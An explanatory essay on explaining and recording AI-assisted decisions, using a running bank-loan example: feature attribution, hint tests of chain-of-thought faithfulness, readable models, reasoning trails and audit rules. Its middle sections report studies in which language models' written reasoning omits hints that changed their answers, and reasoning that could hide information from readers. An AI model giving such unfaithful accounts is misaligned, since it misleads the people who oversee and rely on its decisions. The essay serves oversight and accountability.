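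The methods disagree partly because they calculate different things. When SHAP leaves out an input, it can fill the gap with values from all applicants or only from applicants who resemble this one in other respects. If people with irregular incomes tend to live in certain postcodes, the second approach can give the postcode some points even if the tool never uses it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats disagreement as informative only when the methods make these choices in the same way. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so better software will not remove the problem entirely.

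A bank should therefore choose its method before it sees the results, and record the choice. Otherwise, someone could run three methods and keep the one that gave the postcode the fewest points.

Changing the model can change the explanation too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models across 24 datasets and found that tree-based and linear models had systematically different attributions even when their predictions were identical. If the bank replaced its tool with another that refused exactly the same people, it might have to give them different reasons.

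### Hint tests for language models

Many language models write out a series of steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. No one accountable for the decision wrote these steps, although they read like a record of reasoning.

A *hint test* checks whether a model's explanation leaves out something that changed the answer. Suppose a bank takes 100 old files for which its AI assistant recommends approval, adds the sentence "The branch manager expects a refusal" to each, and runs them again. The assistant now recommends refusing 30 of them. If its explanation mentions the manager in 12 of the 30, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. The other 18 explanations give a different reason, such as irregular income, for a change that the added sentence caused. The bank should also rerun the original files, because some recommendations may change by chance.

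Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their written reasoning defended the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

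In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested two newer models trained to reason at length before answering. When the models had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a more detailed memo is not necessarily more faithful.

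Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The five written kinds of hint changed an answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had little to do with its rate.

These rates depend heavily on the method used to classify the reasoning. Young applied two methods to every case. In the first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 classified whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a keyword search counted any clear mention of the hint as an acknowledgement, and three other models classified the remaining cases.

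| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contained this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

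The professor's opinion is the closest of these to a branch manager's. The two results suggest that models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented their answers as resting on other grounds. A model writing a credit memo could likewise note the manager's view and then argue only from the applicant's income.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A bank therefore cannot compare percentages from different studies, and would learn more by running a test on its own files.

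People who read only a model's final answer miss most of its references to hints that influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. An officer who files only the final answer therefore keeps the less informative part of the output. Some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning.

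### What developers report about their newest models

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026. None of the three companies reported a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, suggested that in some situations its reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less of it in the more powerful ones. Google DeepMind did not report faithfulness systematically in its safety reports.

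A hint test cannot detect every kind of unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman describe two other kinds. In one, a model needs to produce the text to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the calculation. Researchers look for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In the other, the model's choice of words encodes information that a reader would not notice. To look for this, researchers do the same check after rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning.

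OpenAI also found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning substantially better than two earlier models. A model would probably need this ability in order to hide its reasons deliberately, but a model that has the ability does not necessarily use it that way.

### Whether stated reasoning is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an output. To be faithful, they say, it must be logically sound, affect the answer, and include every relevant factor that affected it. They describe a model that wrongly calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct figure, 13, in the next step without mentioning the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer, so the model's answer must have come from something outside the text.

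Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. They took reasoning that had failed a hint test and replaced it with three dots. If the answer then changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer even though it did not mention the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% in one.

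They also had three small models answer the same question repeatedly. Within 16 attempts, one model acknowledged a professor's opinion at least once for nearly 90% of questions. The other two stayed below 50%, and more attempts barely raised the rate for two less obvious kinds of hint. This supports their claim that a model can leave an influence out of one answer and mention it in another. The result is less reassuring for record-keeping, because the bank files only one memo. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its answers would still have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts.

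*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives more support to Barez and colleagues. In a set of 100 examples, adding a cue sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, even in the 37 examples where the model had already given the suggested answer without the cue. An officer therefore cannot tell which steps mattered just by reading them.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. If a model's explanation for refusing an applicant is irregular income, the observer should expect the model to treat a similar applicant with steady pay more favourably. The researchers used five language models as observers and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, on subjects such as heart disease and staff leaving their jobs.

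Explanations from the 18 models tested eliminated between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. An observer who would have been wrong 30 times in 100 would be wrong about 19 to 27 times after reading them. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations of its answers by other models, including stronger ones.

But roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

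Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become less informative as models improve, because better models will stop being misled by the hints. The models in Young's study still switched to the suggested answer in 20% to 45% of runs on average, depending on the model.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues would still use written reasoning to communicate with people if someone verifies it, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. On either view, an assistant's account of its reasoning is useful evidence about its output, but the bank should not treat it as proof.

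### Unfaithful explanations with good reasons in them

An unfaithful explanation can still contain good case reasons. Suppose the sentence about the branch manager leads the assistant to recommend refusal, but its memo mentions only that the applicant's repayments would exceed the bank's 40% limit. The memo is unfaithful because it leaves out what changed the recommendation. The officer can still check the claim about repayments against the applicant's payslips and statements, and if it is right, it supports the refusal.

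The breakdown of the tool's score, by contrast, might be entirely faithful and still include her postcode, which the bank should not use as a reason, and the false claim that her income is irregular.

Checking the facts stated in a memo would not reveal what it had left out, such as ten years of punctual repayments. Such omissions matter less under the 40% rule, where the officer knows which figures he needs and can look for them himself, than at a bank that asks only whether a loan seems prudent.

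The officer therefore cannot record the model's explanation as the reason for the refusal just because the model produced it. The officer can use the explanation to find relevant facts, then confirm them and apply the bank's rule. The refusal then has an independent justification, even if the assistant suggested it first.

### Models that people can read

A bank can avoid some of these problems by using a scoring model that people can read directly, as Rudin recommends. One example is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), developed by Microsoft researchers, which calculates a contribution for each input and adds them together. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains, this gives an exact account of each prediction. The postcode's contribution would be part of the calculation that produced the score, so the bank would not need SHAP or LIME to estimate it afterwards.

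Recent comparisons suggest that an EBM loses little or no accuracy compared with opaque methods on tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. It measured AUC, which for loans is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays. The EBM averaged 0.919, and two widely used opaque methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, averaged 0.917. Sixteen of the datasets were artificial, and the EBM did especially well on those. Going by the published averages, LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the 24 real datasets, which would hardly matter to a bank.

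*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reached a similar result. In its main comparison, the EBM scored 0.843 and the best opaque model 0.844. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while that opaque model took about 19 minutes.

Simpler models can lose much more performance. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, scored within 0.04 of XGBoost on three of seven datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1, but on another it scored 0.476 against XGBoost's 0.942. In the comparison of 40 datasets, the more compact models trailed the leading three by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC on average. However, a short list of rules is easier to read than an EBM with 60 inputs.

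*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, the characteristics of the data indicated which methods would do well. The paper contrasts this with classification, which includes predicting whether someone will default, so a bank would have to compare models on its own past loans. This evidence does not cover credit memos, for which the officer would still need a language model.

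To decide whether to keep the postcode, the bank could also train the same readable model with and without it and compare the two versions' accuracy. If removing the postcode caused a negligible loss of accuracy, the bank could leave it out and would no longer have to justify the 4 points.

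## What a reasoning trail should contain

Four months after a bank refuses her a loan, the applicant complains. The bank's system log has three entries for the morning of the refusal: application received at 9.31, output "high risk" at 10.14, status changed to "refused" at 10.16. The entries would be the same whether the officer followed the flag without reading anything or worked out her repayments first.

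A reasoning trail should let a later reader tell these two cases apart. The officer has to supply most of it because the software has no access to his reasons. He has to supply part of it before 10.14.

### A trail for the loan

Suppose the officer reads the file before the software shows him the flag. His trail could have nine entries.

| Entry | What the officer records |
|---|---|
| Question and rule | Can the bank lend €10,000 over four years? Repayments on all debts may not exceed 40% of net income (lending rule of 1 March). |
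| Evidence examined | Three payslips, each for €2,000 net. Bank statements for the same months, with €600 a month in repayments. |
| Provisional judgement | 10.12: refuse. (€600 + €250) ÷ €2,000 = 42.5%. |
| Output and system version | 10.14: "high risk", from version 3.2 of the tool. |
| What the output changed | Nothing. |
| Case reasons | Repayments would be €50 a month over the €800 limit. |
| Reliance reasons | None, because the refusal does not depend on the flag. |
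| Doubts and dissent | A colleague points out that a debt of €100 a month ends next month, which would bring repayments down to 37.5%. The rule counts every debt on the day of application. The letter will tell her that she can reapply. |
| Decision-maker | A. Novak, credit officer. He may approve or refuse loans of up to €15,000 and override any flag. |

The provisional judgement is useful only if nobody can rewrite it. The software should timestamp and lock the entry, so that any correction appears as a new line. The 10.12 entry is good evidence that the officer had a reason before he saw the flag, whether or not judging first made him more accurate.

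The case reasons repeat the provisional judgement unless the officer learns something after making it. Suppose the flag made him reread the statements and he found another repayment of €80 a month. He should record that the flag prompted the second look, and list the €80 repayment as a case reason.

The dissent is the easiest entry to leave out. The repayments exceed the limit only because the rule counts a debt with one payment left. The applicant would want to know that, as would anyone at the bank reconsidering the rule.

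Most of the entries would change at a bank that has no repayment cap but refuses anyone with more than a 20% chance of default. The officer would record that limit as the rule. If nothing in her file set her apart from similar applicants, of whom 10% default, his provisional judgement would be to approve, and he would have no case reasons for refusing. He would record that the flag reversed his judgement. Under reliance reasons, he would give the tool's tested error rates and the resulting 31% chance of default, with the date of the test and the inputs the tool used. Someone reviewing the refusal would know to examine the test as well as the payslips.

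### A trail for a policy memo

The colleague's objection raises the policy question of whether the bank should ignore debts that are about to end. Suppose an analyst uses a general AI assistant to draft a memo on this for the bank's lending committee. The same nine entries work, although the output is now several pages of prose. The figures are invented.

| Entry | What the analyst records |
|---|---|
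| Question and rule | Should the 40% rule leave out debts that end within three months? The committee will accept a change only if no more than 5% of the extra loans fall into arrears within a year. |
| Evidence examined | 200 loans that officers had approved as exceptions for this reason. Twelve of them (6%) fell into arrears within a year. |
| Provisional judgement | Monday, 9.40, before using the assistant: keep the rule. |
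| Output and system version | Monday, 11.05: the assistant's name and version, her prompt and the full draft. The draft recommends changing the rule and cites an industry survey. It also warns that people often take on new debt when an old one ends. |
| What the output changed | She could not find the survey and deleted the claim. She checked the warning against the 200 files, found that 30 borrowers had taken on new debt within six months, and added this to the memo. |
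| Case reasons | Arrears of 6% are over the 5% limit. Nine of the 12 borrowers in arrears were among the 30 with new debt. |
| Reliance reasons | None. The bank has no error rates for the assistant on questions like this. |
| Doubts and dissent | A branch manager replies that 188 of the 200 borrowers stayed out of arrears, and that two fewer cases of arrears would have met the limit. |
| Decision-maker | The lending committee, with each member's vote. The analyst cannot change the rule. |

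She keeps the prompt because it may have determined the answer. If she had typed "Write a memo in favour of relaxing the rule", the draft's recommendation would not be evidence that the committee should relax it. She keeps the full draft because the supplier may change the assistant, and the same prompt could produce a different draft a month later.

The memo also needs to list a source for each factual claim and the name of the person who opened that source. West Midlands Police had no such list for its claim about the football match that never took place. In the analyst's memo, the list would have had a blank next to the industry survey.

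The effect of AI output is harder to identify in a memo than in a loan decision. An assistant can influence which options a memo considers and what it leaves out, and comparing the draft with the final text will not reveal an option missing from both. The committee can also compare both with her note from 9.40, but this helps only if she wrote more than "keep the rule".

### Records of the system around the decision

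Neither trail records why the bank set its limit at 40% or who tested version 3.2 of the tool. The bank can record these once rather than in every file. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose that organisations keep records of the whole process, from the first plan for a system to any later investigation. They call a process with suitable records *reviewable*, and divide it into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For commissioning, the bank would keep its reasons for buying the tool, its risk assessment and its contract with the supplier.

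For individual decisions, they want records of "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to depart from the written procedure. An instruction in the bank's manual to do the sum first is not evidence that this officer did it.

Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to record, rather than everything, information that is accurate, complete, proportionate to the need, and both relevant and comprehensible to the person who will judge it. If the bank answered the applicant's complaint with 300 pages of logs, she would find it harder to work out what had happened, whether or not the bank intended that.

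Cobbe and colleagues base their reviewability framework on English administrative law, under which courts mostly review how a public body reached its decision rather than whether the decision was right. That law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so a bank could arguably make its process reviewable without any officer writing down why a particular refusal was correct. The trail's entry for case reasons fills that gap. Cobbe and colleagues did not test their framework in an organisation.

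*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents software for part of this. It records technical events, such as a new model version, and human decisions about the system in one sequence. A manager who approves a version or waives a normal control records who is responsible, the reason and what the approval covers.

The software protects each entry with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later altered an entry, its code would no longer match its contents. A person who controlled the whole file could recalculate that code and all the later ones, so stronger versions add digital signatures or an outside timestamping service. These measures can't detect an entry that was false from the start. For example, if the officer saw the flag on a colleague's screen at 10.05,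 his "provisional" judgement at 10.12 would still have a valid hash.

Ojewale and colleagues invent two scenarios, one of which involves a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could see from the trail which version was running and who had approved it, but the bank would still have to interview staff to learn why the customer got that advice. The software is a proof of concept, and the researchers leave for later study how auditors would use such trails and whether having one changes how people behave.

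### Complete logs that cannot answer a question

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a complete, tamper-proof log can still be useless as evidence. Suppose a court asks whether the officer could have overridden the flag, a question similar to the one Janssen uses. A log that contains only actions and times shows that the officer refused the loan at 10.16, but not whether he had the authority to approve it at that moment or enough time to intervene.

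According to Janssen, a record can settle such a question only if it classifies events in the terms the law uses, for instance by marking a message as containing protected data. It must also connect the events in the way needed to answer the question, for instance by showing that the data in the message came from a particular file. In the loan trail, the last entry states the officer's authority. The times show that he had at least two minutes after the flag appeared, but not how many minutes the bank allows per file, so the bank should add that allowance to its general records.

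The argument is nearly true by definition, since nobody can read a fact from a record that does not contain it. Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if organisations' records already had both features. He plans to test his claim by giving panels of experts the same cases with different records: a plain log, a log that also shows the connections between events, or a log with both connections and legal categories. If the experts with the plain log do equally well, his claim fails. He has not yet reported results.

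He also limits the argument to yes-or-no questions about particular events, so it does not cover whether the refusal was fair. A bank should therefore list the questions that the applicant, an auditor and a court are likely to ask, then check that the trail contains the information needed to answer each one. A bank that only logs more events may still be unable to answer any of them.

### Records that the model writes

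The officer needs several minutes to complete his trail, whereas an AI system can record its steps as it works. In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) says that an explanation should record the reasoning as it happened, not summarise it afterwards. His software, Cognitive Core, divides a case into separate operations, such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging a provisional conclusion. Each operation adds its result to a hashed record. The software also records why it chose the next operation before carrying it out.

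Seck tested Cognitive Core on 11 appeals by patients whose health insurer had refused to authorise treatment, and compared it with two common ways of prompting a language model. His case-by-case results show that Cognitive Core decided nine appeals correctly and the other methods five and four, although the totals he prints are each one higher. Cognitive Core sent both of its wrong decisions to a person before they could take effect, while the other methods' errors had no such check.

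That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Cognitive Core held seven of the 11 cases for a person and the other methods had no comparable way to hold any. Seck, the sole author, also chose the cases to expose the weaknesses his design addresses, and all 11 come from one field. The test measured how many decisions were right and which ones went to a person, but not whether anyone who read the record could understand or defend a decision.

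Recording each step as it happens means nobody can invent the steps after a complaint arrives. But a language model writes most of the text, and models' written reasoning can leave out what changed their answer, so a step recorded at the time can be as unfaithful as a summary written later. The parts that ordinary software calculates, such as the proportion of applicable rules the system checked, are more reliable. A bank could similarly let its software record the times, the tool's version and the documents the officer opened, and leave the officer to write the reasons.

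### What auditors have to write down

HKICPA's *Audit Documentation*, the Hong Kong version of the international standard, requires auditors of company accounts to keep a file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The file must also explain the significant judgements behind those conclusions. In the loan example, deciding to count a debt with one payment left would be such a judgement, but adding €600 and €250 would not.

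The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical experience and a reasonable understanding of auditing, the relevant rules, and the client's business and industry. The reader is therefore an expert. By analogy, the loan trail could be brief and technical if another credit officer could follow it. The applicant would need a plain-language letter, which the bank could write from the trail.

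*AS 1215*, a standard from the US audit oversight board (PCAOB), requires auditors' files to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The board also says that initials next to checklist steps need supporting documents. A lending system with a box marked "I have reviewed this file" has the same weakness as unsupported initials, because an officer can tick it without opening a payslip. It is harder for the officer to enter the repayment figure without doing the work.

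Auditors must also prepare their documentation promptly. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, the board cut the maximum time for assembling the final file from 45 days to 14. The officer's provisional judgement needs a stricter limit, because it is evidence of his independent view only if he writes it before he sees the flag.

These rules specify what a file must contain, but they are not evidence that such files lead to better decisions. An audit also costs far more than a consumer loan decision, so a bank can use the experienced-reader test with a smaller file.

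### A second officer who has not seen the output

A trail can be clear to an experienced reader and still misrepresent the decision. A bank could look for this with a blind check, such as the untested example below.

The bank gives a second officer the payslips, the statements and the lending rule. It hides the tool's output, the first officer's decision and his trail. She decides the case and then defends her decision to a colleague, who may ask anything about the file. She reads the trail only after this, and says whether it explains what the first officer did.

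If the second officer also refuses the loan because repayments would come to 42.5% of income, the file supports the refusal without the flag. This does not prove that the first officer did the calculation, since he could have followed the flag and been right by luck. It also does not show that the rule is sensible. In the Dutch benefits affair, a second official could have applied the same harsh rule to the same missing €300 and also demanded the whole €10,000.

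Agreement is also weak evidence when almost every decision is the same. If two officers each refuse 90% of flagged applicants, and their choices are unrelated, they will still agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

If the two officers disagree, the first may have followed the flag, one of them may have misread a payslip, or the rule may be unclear about a debt that ends next month. If the second officer cannot reach any decision, the file probably lacks evidence that the first officer either did not keep or never had.

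A pattern across many files is more informative. Suppose the bank picks 50 flagged and 50 unflagged files at random and mixes them so that the second officers cannot guess which are which. They disagree with the first officers about 15 flagged files, all of them refusals by the first officers, but about only one unflagged file. The flag is an obvious possible cause, but flagged applicants may also be closer to the 40% limit, where officers are more likely to disagree anyway. To separate these explanations, the bank could give the same 50 flagged files to a third group of officers who do see the flag. If they also refuse the 15 disputed applicants, the flag probably changed the decisions.

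At the bank with the 20% risk limit, the second officer would often approve applicants whom the first had refused, because she does not have the information in the flag. These disagreements would show which refusals depend on the flag, though not that those refusals were wrong. The bank could then check that the trails for those refusals contain reliance reasons and do not give the payslips as the reason for refusal.

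### How record-keeping affects staff

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when organisations change how they work in order to produce records. The title is the paper's term for those changes and their side effects. It is adapted from an earlier theory by Agre, who argued that organisations often have to rearrange people's work before computers can track it.

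They recruited 400 professionals with software development experience through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Those who had worked with or managed algorithmic systems could take the full survey, which closed at 100 participants. The participants came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

Fifty-eight participants said record-keeping had changed their organisations, and 50 of them called the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people altering large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. Forty-seven per cent said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one participant mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

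The survey is good evidence that these side effects occur, but it cannot show how common they are. The sample was small and came from one online service, and the participants described their colleagues' behaviour. They also answered about records of algorithmic systems in general, and few of those records would resemble a reasoning trail.

A trail would be especially easy to misuse, because the times that show the officer judged first also show how long he took. If his manager ranks officers by speed, he has a reason to enter "refuse" at once and do the sum later, if at all. The trail would then record a judgement he had not made. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict how they use such records to monitor workers, and regularly check that the records still describe the work accurately. A bank could, for instance, let complaint handlers and auditors read the trails, log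 who opens each one, and bar the use of trails in performance reviews.

### Lawsuits, privacy and reasons written by an assistant

A court can often order an organisation to hand over internal records in a lawsuit. An officer who knows this may write with the opposing lawyer in mind rather than his colleagues. "Repayments exceed the limit" is safe to write, but "the rule seems harsh here because a debt ends next month" could appear in the applicant's claim. Officers would probably become less candid in the dissent entry first. The bank can reduce the risk by requiring an answer to every objection, like the officer's explanation of which debts the rule counts, but some trails will still help the person who is suing.

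Staff may also be tempted to keep no records, but this protects an organisation only until someone asks why they are missing. The apparent order to shred minutes about Horizon did not protect the Post Office.

Under the GDPR, the bank should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and delete them when it no longer needs them. One participant in the survey by Chappidi and colleagues believed almost the opposite, that the GDPR and similar rules required "endless retention" of business records. The bank could keep each trail for as long as the applicant can realistically complain or sue, though this may differ from the statutory retention period for its system logs.

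Deleting her income from an old entry would break the chain of hashes. The bank can avoid this by storing the personal details separately and keeping only their hash in the chain. It can then delete the details on time and still show that nobody altered the remaining entries. The trail should also refer to the payslips in the loan file rather than include copies.

AI assistants create a newer problem. The officer could paste the file and the flag into an assistant, ask it to fill in all nine entries, and within seconds have a neat trail that includes a plausible doubt and a reply to it. If the same assistant had recommended the refusal, the trail would repeat its assessment and contain none of the officer's own reasoning.

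A locked provisional judgement makes this harder, provided the officer enters it before he can see any output and without the assistant's help. The bank can also require staff to mark text that an assistant wrote. The blind check would expose reasons that the file does not support, but it would miss correct reasons that the officer never considered. To find those, someone would have to ask him about a recent file.

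### How much to write

No organisation could afford a full trail for every use of AI, and a rule that required one would produce careless entries. The effort should depend on how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone, how many people it affects and how easily the organisation can reverse it. It should also increase when the output changed the result. One possible scale is:

| Decision | Trail | Check |
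|---|---|---|
| Rewording an internal email | None | None |
| Approving a small loan within the rule | Repayment figure, entered before the flag appears | A few files a year |
| Refusing a loan | All nine entries, with times and versions filled in by software | Blind check of a random sample |
| Dismissing an employee, changing the lending rule or closing a factory | All nine entries, a source for every claim and a written answer to each objection | A second person reaches a view before the decision takes effect |

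Suppose the bank refuses 200 of every 1,000 applicants and a full trail takes the officer three extra minutes. Writing full trails only for refusals would take 10 extra hours, compared with 50 for all 1,000 applications. If each blind check takes 15 minutes, checking one refusal in 20 would add two and a half hours.

This scale could bias decisions. If refusing a loan means three more minutes of writing, an officer with a queue of files may approve people who cannot afford to repay. The bank should therefore require the repayment figure for every application, and its software should warn the officer when he tries to approve a loan over the limit. An approval over the limit would also need the full trail, so he could not avoid the writing by approving the loan.
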